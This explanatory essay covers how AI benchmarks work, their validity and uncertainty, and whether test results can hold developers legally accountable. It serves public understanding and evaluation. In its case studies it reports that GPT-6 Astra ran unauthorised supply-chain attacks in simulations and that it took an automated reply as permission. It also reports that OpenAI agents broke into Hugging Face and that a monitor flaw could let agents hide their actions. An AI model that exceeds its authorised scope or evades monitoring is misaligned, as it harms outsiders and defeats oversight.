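# Benchmarks and legal guardrails: what tests of AI systems can and cannot do to hold development to account

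## What is an AI benchmark, and what is a legal guardrail?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A legal guardrail is a legal rule that limits or sets conditions on what AI developers may do. Researchers originally ran benchmarks to find out whose method worked best, and a funding agency used the scores to help choose between speech recognisers. Developers now also quote scores when they release and market a model, and legislators have started to rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that the European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks in several provisions. Benchmark scores may therefore help determine which legal duties a company has.

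The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a fixed surface to support a level "bench" for the measuring rod, and then used it as a reference point for other heights. In computing, the first benchmarks measured hardware performance and helped buyers choose between machines, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). Machine learning took up the idea in the 1980s, when IBM and DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted a scheme called the Common Task Framework, chiefly for speech recognition and machine translation. Every team worked on the same problem with the same public data, and the organisers scored the results on data that no team had seen, so that a program could not do well by memorising its examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten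 characters, but that DARPA had the money and authority to make them the norm. Holding back some data for testing was already an old practice by then, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) attributes the change in the field to the reuse of the same datasets as a common yardstick. These benchmarks were used to compare systems, but applying a law usually means deciding whether one particular system is good enough, which cannot be determined from a ranking.

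### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Benchmarks for current systems can be divided into four parts. The first is what the test should measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls this the measurement construct in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The second part is the tasks, which stand in for the construct. The third is the metric, the rule that turns the system's answers or actions into a score. The fourth is the harness, the software around the model during the test,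 including its tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so a benchmark also needs construct validity, meaning that the score supports a claim about what the test is said to measure.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot refuses to help people do harm. She writes 200 harmful requests, sends each to the chatbot once, and has a second language model label every reply as a refusal or an answer. The chatbot refuses 190, so its score is 95%.

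She now knows how often this version of the model refused these requests, in her wording, with one attempt each and her grader judging what counted as a refusal. She can use this result to compare models. If a rival refuses only 120 of the same 200 requests under the same conditions, it does worse at this task. She can also use it to check a claim. If the developer had promised that its model refuses every request of this kind, ten transcripts would be enough to disprove it.

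However, the metric counts all ten failures equally, whether the model wrote rude poems or instructions for making a nerve agent. For risk assessment, the International Network suggests worst-case statistics as an alternative to an average, which here would mean reading the ten replies. The grader may also be wrong. If it mislabels five replies in the same direction, the score is off by 2.5 percentage points, so testers should check an automated grader against human judgement on a sample.

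Testing each request only once also hides how consistently a model refuses. Language models do not always give the same reply to the same prompt, so two very different models could both score 95%. The first complies with the same ten requests every time and never with the others. The second complies with any request about one time in twenty. Someone who sends the second model the same request twenty times has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of getting at least one answer, assuming that the attempts are independent. The tester could tell the two models apart by repeating each request, but she would then have to choose between reporting the average refusal rate over all attempts and the share of requests that the model refuses every time. With twenty attempts per request, the second model would score about 95% on the first metric but only about 36% on the second.

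Her result doesn't show how often the model would refuse requests in other languages, disguised requests, or requests involving kinds of harm she didn't think of. A standard calculation would put the refusal rate for a larger pool of requests between 91% and 97%, but only if her 200 were drawn from that pool at random, and she wrote them herself. She also included no harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

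### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Her test also doesn't measure whether the chatbot could do much damage if it complied. A model can decline a question about nerve agents whether or not it has the chemistry knowledge to answer it. Testers therefore distinguish three kinds of test. A capability test measures what a system can do when testers try to get its best performance. A propensity test measures what it tends to do in given circumstances. A safeguard test measures whether the protections in or around the model, such as refusal training or a filter, stop people from getting harmful help. The 200 requests are the mildest kind of safeguard test, because nobody tries to get around the protections.

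The three need different set-ups. In a capability test, a refusal looks like a wrong answer and makes the model seem weaker than it is, so testers may want the safeguards off. In a safeguard test, they need them on. The International Network asks testers to record whether the safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Without that information, a score is hard to use as a measure of either capability or safeguards.

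They also support different claims. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. This use is best justified when the model fails the test. If skilled testers try hard to draw out a dangerous ability and do not find it, it matters less what the model is inclined to do or who is asking. If they did not try hard, the failure shows very little. A success shows that harm is possible, but how likely it is depends on the model's propensities, the safeguards and who has access.

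OpenAI describes a propensity test in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. It built the test after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. At face value, that is a large improvement in behaviour in situations like those tested, but it is not evidence that Astra lacks the skill to break into systems. The figures are also OpenAI's own, and a reader would need to know whether Astra also ran without production safeguards before crediting the whole difference to the model.

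A safeguard result goes out of date the soonest of the three, because it applies to a particular set of protections. If the developer changes the filter, somebody has to rerun the test.

### One model, two scores

The harness can change a score more than the choice of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a capability benchmark made of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September 2026.

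The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The testers also allowed different amounts of reasoning effort for the two headline scores, but that explains almost none of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

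Both figures are valid, and ARC Prize treats them as answers to separate questions. The Standard figure shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the equipment its maker built for it. Someone ranking companies needs the Standard figure, but the other is more relevant to anyone worried about what a customer could do with the product, because customers can have the equipment too.

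Scores can mislead when people compare results from different harnesses. The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, a technology news site that had itself printed the comparison, explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump from 7.8%. Sol's low score was also partly due to its setup. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of retaining reasoning and turning on compaction.

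No law attaches a duty to ARC-AGI-3. If one did, at a score of 80%, the duty would apply to Astra with only one of the two harnesses. A statute that named only the benchmark would let the developer choose which harness to use, and therefore whether the duty applied.

### Red teaming, audits and monitoring

A benchmark is only one way of checking a system. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly when time, expertise or money is short. The main alternatives examine different things, as the example of the chatbot that scored 95% shows.

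In red teaming, people attack the system and change their approach as they learn. A red team would take the 190 requests that the chatbot refused and try to get it to comply by rewording them, splitting them up or putting them in a story. The team may well find failures that nobody had thought to list. However, the results are a poor basis for comparison, because two teams will try different things and one may be more skilled.

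An audit examines the developer as well as the model. The auditor asks who wrote the 200 requests, whether the company had trained its model on them beforehand, and whether anyone acted on the ten failures. Monitoring after release gathers records of actual use, such as user complaints, incident reports or logs. It can reveal requests that neither the tester nor the red team thought of, but by then somebody may already have received the answer.

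### The kinds of legal rule

Engineers use "guardrail" for filters and other technical protections, for which "safeguard" is clearer, and politicians use it for almost any proposal to regulate AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum reserve the word for fixed rules that ban something or prescribe a design or a level of performance. They argue that such rules mostly suit AI badly, and favour a "leash", which is a duty on firms to manage their own risks under supervision. Fixed rules and leashes are both guardrails in the broader sense, because both bind the developer.

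A more useful division goes by what the law commands. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for hazardous industries in the United States, asks whether a rule orders an action or a result, and whether it aims at one cause of a problem or at the problem as a whole. That yields rules on design, on measured performance and on management process, plus liability after harm. Disclosure duties have no fixed place in the scheme, since a legislature may want them either to inform buyers or to make a firm face its own risks. Applied to a chatbot and harmful requests, the rules might look like this:

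| Kind of rule | Example outside AI | Version for the chatbot | Does it need a test of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Install a filter of a specified type | No. An inspector can check that the filter is there |
| Measured performance | The electrical component must pass a shock test | Refuse at least 95% of a specified set of requests | Yes, always |
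| Management process | Set up and run a safety management programme | Search for requests that get through, fix them, keep records | The law need not name one, but the firm can hardly comply without testing |
| Disclosure | Report how much the plant pollutes | Publish the refusal rate and the method behind it | Only if the law asks for results |
| Liability after harm | Pay for the oil spill | Pay compensation when an answer leads to injury | No, though old test results may be evidence of what the firm knew |

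Only the performance rule depends entirely on the test. Whoever drafts it has to specify the requests, the grader, the number of attempts and the harness in the law, or appoint somebody to specify them, and the rule will miss whatever the 95% figure fails to measure. Coglianese argues more generally in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator who sets a performance standard must be able to state the outcome clearly and then monitor it. He doubts that regulators can do either for many algorithms.

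His doubt is more convincing for some systems than for others. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes, because everybody knows what brakes are for. A general-purpose language model has no set list of uses, but they allow exceptions even for these models. A law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. A benchmark much like the 200 requests could check compliance with that requirement reasonably well, though not with a duty to be safe.

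Management rules leave the choice of a test to the firm instead of the legislature. Coglianese prefers these rules but admits that they can become routine paperwork, and he wants regulators who can judge the quality of what the firm does.

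## How do we know that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure?

A regulator judging a firm's choice of test must be able to tell whether the test is a good one, and a high score does not show that. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that identified collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in the data showed one. The model had learned to spot the drain, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Its original score partly reflected an ability to recognise patients whom doctors had already treated, so it was a poor guide for a hospital that wanted to find untreated ones.

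The model's correct answers were counted accurately, but they did not support the claim that it could recognise the disease. The score therefore lacked construct validity, an idea that psychologists developed in the 1950s for traits such as personality. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and doubtful for another. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, but they want more argument before anyone treats a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

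### Kinds of validity

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. The AIME, an American maths competition that some testers reuse for AI, forbids calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that results on these problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. AIME results alone therefore would not support a claim about a model's ability in mathematics as a whole.

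A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance somewhere else, usually in real use. Several models have done well on bar exams, but Eriksson and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The exam may still be informative about people, because someone who can pass it usually has other skills that legal work requires, but a language model that passes may not have those skills. To test whether the exam has predictive validity for models, researchers would have to give several of them real legal work and see whether those with higher exam scores did it better.

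The other two kinds come from comparing tests with each other. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by one of Bean's co-authors, illustrates this with two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with FrontierMath scores, we would have no reason to think that MATH measured anything specifically mathematical.

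Kearns's data contain examples of both. Two sets of puzzles that involve looking up attributes in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, had a correlation of 0.93 across thousands of models (1 would mean that they ranked the models identically). A set about sports and a set about who is lying had a correlation of only 0.11. High agreement is not conclusive, though, since two tests can agree because they share a flaw.

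### How often do benchmark authors check?

Bean and colleagues looked at how often the people who build benchmarks provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 results down to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of these and answered the same questions about each.

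Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, so about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Benchmarks for alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) often dealt with contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

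The evidence behind the 53.4% varies widely in strength. Some authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Hardly any checked predictive validity directly. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but their appendix shows that most of these were benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23, or about 5%, compared their results with results from a setting closer to real use.

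These figures are less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average, which is 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on whether a paper had defined its subject 53.7% of the time, when coin tosses would match 50% of the time. The 78.2% could therefore be well off. Agreement was also low on whether a definition was contested (0.32) and whether the authors had addressed validity (0.31). Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for the use of statistics, although an error bar should be easier to spot than a definition.

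The review also covers only conference papers up to the end of 2024, so it leaves out most benchmarks that companies publish themselves and everything researchers have built since then for newer systems. It is good evidence that academic authors often skipped the argument for validity, but a benchmark may still be good without one.

### What an error bar covers

It is surprising that so few papers reported any uncertainty, because the basic calculation takes one line. For a score *p* on *n* independent requests, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The chatbot in the earlier example refused 95% of 200 harmful requests, which gives √(0.95 × 0.05/200) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. In roughly 95% of random samples, the score falls within two standard errors of the true rate, so the interval runs from about 92% to 98%. (The range of 91% to 97% given earlier comes from the Wilson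 method, a refinement that works better for scores close to 100%.)

Suppose a rival chatbot refuses 184 requests, or 92%. If each model had been tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the three-point difference would be about 2.5 points, so the test could not show which model refuses more often. Giving both models the same requests usually reduces the uncertainty, because some requests are hard for both. A larger sample also helps, but the tester needs four times as many requests to halve the error, and about 1,800 to get an interval of plus or minus one point.

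The formula is valid only if the requests are independent as well as randomly sampled. Suppose she had twenty ideas and wrote ten versions of each, and the chatbot treats all versions of an idea alike. Her ten failures would then all come from one idea. She would effectively have 20 observations instead of 200, and the standard error would be about 5 points.

The calculation also leaves out any error that pushes the results in one direction. If the grader is too lenient, or the requests are all in English, testing 200,000 requests will produce the same wrong answer as testing 200, with a much narrower interval around it. A small error bar is therefore not evidence of construct validity. The X-ray model's error bar would have been very small if its developers had tested it on enough images with chest drains.

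The formula allows for some randomness in the chatbot's replies, as long as they vary independently of each other. Whole runs of a test can still differ a lot. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports on SimpleAudit, a tool that scores the safety of models out of 100. For the safer models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the score based on ten runs. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though this is slightly understated because the nine runs were among the same ten. We can't assume the 8.3-point gap would hold for a different kind of test, such as the 200 requests. But if a tester runs her whole test several times and publishes the spread, readers don't have to rely on the formula alone.

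### Combining several tests

Adding more questions of the same kind does not remove the error caused by a benchmark's peculiarities, such as confusing instructions or an awkward answer format. Averaging the results of several benchmarks can reduce this error, except for the part that comes from flaws they all share. If four tests measure the same ability and each has an independent error of 6 points, their average has an error of 3 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests.

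Researchers who average scores across tests give every test the same weight and assume that all the tests measure the same thing. Statisticians can check this assumption with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, an AI system's score on a test equals a loading times the system's underlying ability, plus an error. The loading measures how strongly the score depends on the ability, and the error covers whatever is specific to the test. If there are several abilities, the test has a separate loading for each. Only the scores are known, so statisticians look for the loadings and abilities that best reproduce the correlations between tests across many systems. Tests whose scores rise and fall together get high loadings on the same ability, or "factor". If the maths tests load on one factor and the history tests on another, that is evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity.

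Kearns applied this method to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of puzzles. The models came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the puzzle sets. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in models from the same leaderboard and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect model size, measured by the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a model. Size alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in his dominant factor.

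Something similar would happen if a school gave the same exams to pupils aged six to sixteen. The older pupils would do better in every subject, so a factor analysis would find a strong general ability factor that mostly reflected age. The factor is not meaningless, since older pupils do know more and larger models do tend to perform better. However, it can't show that a model has a distinct talent for deduction, say, and a regulator may learn little from it beyond what the parameter count already shows.

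Kearns solves this by including model size in the calculation. He treats each ability as the sum of a part predicted from the logarithm of the model's size and a remainder specific to that model. He also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since a model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right and no model can score above 100%. With both changes, three factors replace the dominant one. Two have similar weight, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and the third accounts for 14%.

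Other results in the thesis make this solution less convincing. Kearns used the estimated abilities to predict scores on puzzle sets he had left out. The predictions were better than the main rival method's on 12 of the 19 sets, but the average improvement was well within what chance would produce. When he used the S-shaped curve without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The warning that size can be mistaken for ability is better supported than the proposed solution, although size still leaves more than half of the variation in the dominant factor unexplained.

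The same approach works for the individual questions in a benchmark. Exam designers use item response theory to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to safety tests. On one of them, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, so they looked almost equally safe, but the method still found large differences between them. In the chatbot example, it would matter which ten requests got through as well as how many. But the method can only separate models on whatever the questions measure, so if they measure something other than safety, it will rank the models precisely on that instead. Estimates near the top also depend on very few failures, since a model that scores 99.9% has failed about one item in a thousand.

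### Safety scores that rise with capability

If one general factor affects scores on most benchmarks, it may affect scores on safety benchmarks too. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with the models' general capability and the amount of computation used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. Eriksson and colleagues list several benchmarks for which this was true, including ETHICS, which covers moral judgement; TruthfulQA, which covers common falsehoods; and AdvGLUE, which uses text altered to make models err.

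A benchmark whose scores rise as models get larger has poor discriminant validity as a measure of safety. A developer could train a larger model and announce the higher score as an improvement in safety without having done any work on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

A safety score that correlates with capability may still be useful. A more capable model may give fewer false answers because it knows more, and a user who wants true answers benefits whatever the reason. But the score doesn't show that the developer's safety work succeeded, or that further progress will also reduce the harms that greater capability makes worse, such as help with weapons. A low correlation isn't a sign of quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero with capability.

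Later evidence is mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In its original group of 21 models, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.45, so more capable models tended to be less safe. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07, and for all 40 it was −0.16. The change is not very surprising, because a correlation of −0.45 in only 21 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to almost zero.

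The audit also compared models from the same developer and found correlations that varied in sign and averaged close to zero. Models from different developers could differ in safety even when they had similar scores on knowledge tests. That would make sense if safety depends partly on developers' choices, and a test that picks up such differences is measuring something besides capability. The audit does not refute Ren and colleagues, who looked at older models and mostly different benchmarks. But it means researchers have to check a safety benchmark on current models before they can say whether it really measures capability.

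The audit found more trouble with convergent validity, which it tested by checking whether agent-safety benchmarks predict how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, had the strongest link to jailbreak resistance, but under one assumption about missing results that link was no longer clearly different from zero. Two other benchmarks, R-Judge and InjecAgent, showed no significant link individually. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise risky behaviour in records of what agents did, and InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads.

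These two may be poor tests, or they may measure something else. A model could be good at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page and bad at refusing a determined user. If so, "safety" is not a single quantity that all these benchmarks could measure, and a developer who reports a good safety score should say which kind of safety the benchmark tested.

### Which faults can better design repair?

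Eriksson and colleagues draw on about 110 studies published between 2014 and 2024 to describe nine groups of faults in benchmarks, one of which concerns construct validity. Their review does not sort the faults by how easily a benchmark's designer could fix them, but its examples make a rough sorting possible.

| Fault | Example | Can the designer repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data, labels or documentation | Chest drains in the X-rays | Mostly, by checking the data and publishing how it was made |
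| Weak construct validity | Fairness tests that leave "stereotype" undefined | Partly. A definition helps, but people may still dispute it |
| Neglect of the social setting | No medical benchmarks for the tasks that clinicians most want help with | Partly, by asking the users first |
| Narrow range | Mostly English text, tested once | Mostly, at extra cost |
| Commercial roots | Companies use scores to attract customers and investors | No |
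| Gaming | Test questions end up in the training data | Partly, by keeping questions secret |
| Acceptance by habit | A benchmark becomes standard because a popular model used it | No. The users have to choose differently |
| Rapid progress in AI | The leading models reach the maximum score | Only for a while, with harder tasks |
| Unknown risks | An attack that nobody has thought of | No |

The researchers found these studies by following references from one critical paper, and kept only those that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. The review therefore lists what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

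Many of the repairs are ordinary good practice. One study in the review found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results, which any designer could supply. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define what they want to measure, test its components separately, choose a representative sample of tasks, report uncertainty and study the errors that models make. They also recommend separating the ability in question from incidental ones. If a model has to answer in a strict format, for instance, the designer can test whether it can produce that format, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. An error analysis might have revealed that the X-ray model relied on drains, because its misses would have been concentrated among patients without them.

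These repairs cost money and sometimes conflict. Multiple-choice questions are cheap to mark but rarely resemble real use, and the more realistic free-text answers are harder to grade. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a short summary of the review, recommends benchmarks that cover real-world capabilities and several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Few designers could meet all of its conditions, and Eriksson and colleagues doubt that the repairs proposed so far have solved the problems.

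Careful design cannot settle disputes over definitions. A designer can state exactly what she means by "fair" and build a good test of it, but no dataset can show that her definition is the right one. A law that relied on her benchmark would also adopt her definition, and people who reject that definition would have good reason to reject the score.

Unknown risks are harder still to test for, because a benchmark can include only what its designer has thought of. In 2023, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it responded with several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive. Somebody writing a list of 200 harmful requests would have had no reason to include that one. Designers could add it after the researchers published it, but their benchmarks would still lack the next attack of this kind.

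## When can a test result be used to hold a developer to account?

A benchmark can measure what it is meant to and still have no effect on the company whose model it tests. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI developer, the forum could be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee.

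Suppose the developer in the earlier example announces that its chatbot refused 95% of 200 harmful requests. This informs readers, but nobody can make the developer explain the ten failures, nobody has decided whether 95% is good enough, and the developer faces no consequences if it isn't. If there is a forum to hold the developer to account, it can start from this score.

### What does a forum need besides the score?

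To pass judgement, a forum needs a threshold that was set before the result came in. Otherwise, when a model scores 95%, the developer can call that excellent and its critics can insist on 99%. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets such thresholds. Sarah Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, explains that a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level and therefore required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

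The result had a consequence, but OpenAI was judging its own model. The threshold is also open to interpretation. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra, so another judge might have placed the model below the threshold. OpenAI chose the stricter reading. To enforce the threshold against an unwilling developer, a forum would need a definition that specifies the test and the conditions as well as the level.

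The tester also needs enough access to look for problems that the developer hasn't mentioned. In 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws. After further analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. Had the team stopped earlier, it would have reported the flaws as harmless. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It found little misbehaviour, but Gooding reports that Apollo did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the test was short and Astra often remarked that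 it was being tested.

The tested version has to match the one the forum is asking about. Developers train a model in stages and may give testers an early snapshot. If testers see only that snapshot, the developer can dismiss a bad result by saying it has since fixed the problem, and a good result may not hold for the product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early snapshots and the final launch candidates, which largely avoids the problem. The safeguards have to match too. A forum that wants to know how a company controls its models before release has to look at unreleased ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

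A forum can't ask good questions about a finding unless the report lets other people check it. In July and August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose anything it removed. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, so the public has only the company's word that the repairs worked. There are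 good reasons not to publish instructions for defeating a monitoring system, but they don't apply to whether the vulnerabilities have been fixed.

Timing matters because the most important decision is usually whether to release the model, and a report that arrives after release can't inform that decision. The two evaluators finished their work on 11 August, and the summary appeared about ten weeks later, on 22 October. A delay can be justified while the company repairs a flaw, and a late report may still be useful as evidence in a lawsuit.

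Finally, someone must be able to act on the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models for years. But the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AISI's first report on trends in the models' abilities was not meant to make policy recommendations. OpenAI gives AISI and CAISI access under voluntary agreements. A court has more power. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control". These are allegations about incidents, not a benchmark score, but OpenAI will have to answer them.

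### The Astra result of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models carry out attacks that nobody asked for. The models worked on cybersecurity tasks in a simulation, so they could not touch any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

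OpenAI had said the opposite about the two newer models. In the company's own test, described earlier, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, and OpenAI maintains that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. It also has evidence from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

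Both sets of results could be right, because the rate depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier version of AISI's test, run before Astra's release, the model pursued attacks on outside software in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When they explicitly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). If the samples were independent, the standard error of the 12% figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the drop. In the later test, Astra still occasionally completed an attack when the instructions confined it to a list of local systems.

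Astra's defenders can therefore quote 0% or 0.4%, while its critics can quote 12% or 29.2%. A threshold fixed beforehand would have settled which set-up counted and what rate was too high, but AISI reported its rates without one. A rule that an AI system should never attack outsiders on its own initiative is reasonable for the real world, but even with that rule in place of a threshold, a forum would still have to decide how much a breach in a simulation should count.

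AISI had much better access. It received the model before the public did, and it could run the tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block this kind of activity. It also read the transcripts, which showed behaviour that the percentages don't. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A regulator could ask OpenAI what it has done to stop its models from treating an automated message as consent.

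The version tested is a weaker point in the evidence. AISI tested a pre-release model with the classifiers off, and OpenAI's customers don't get that model. The 29.2% is evidence of what Astra tends to do in such simulations, not the rate at which the product attacks people. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI can fairly reply that its safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, but whether they do needs a separate test. According to Gooding, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra that its monitoring runs alongside the model without holding up each action, that coverage varies between products, and that harm can occur before the system intervenes.

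The result also came late. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records that OpenAI started to deploy Astra on 3 September, at first to selected organisations. AISI published the comparison 25 days later. OpenAI had disclosed the problem by including the earlier figures of 12% and 0.4% in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. But the launch announcement left them out, as Gooding points out, and most people read the announcement.

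AISI could warn the public, but it could not order OpenAI to delay the release or add a safeguard. A forum could draw good questions from the episode, but the episode gave it no authority to require answers.

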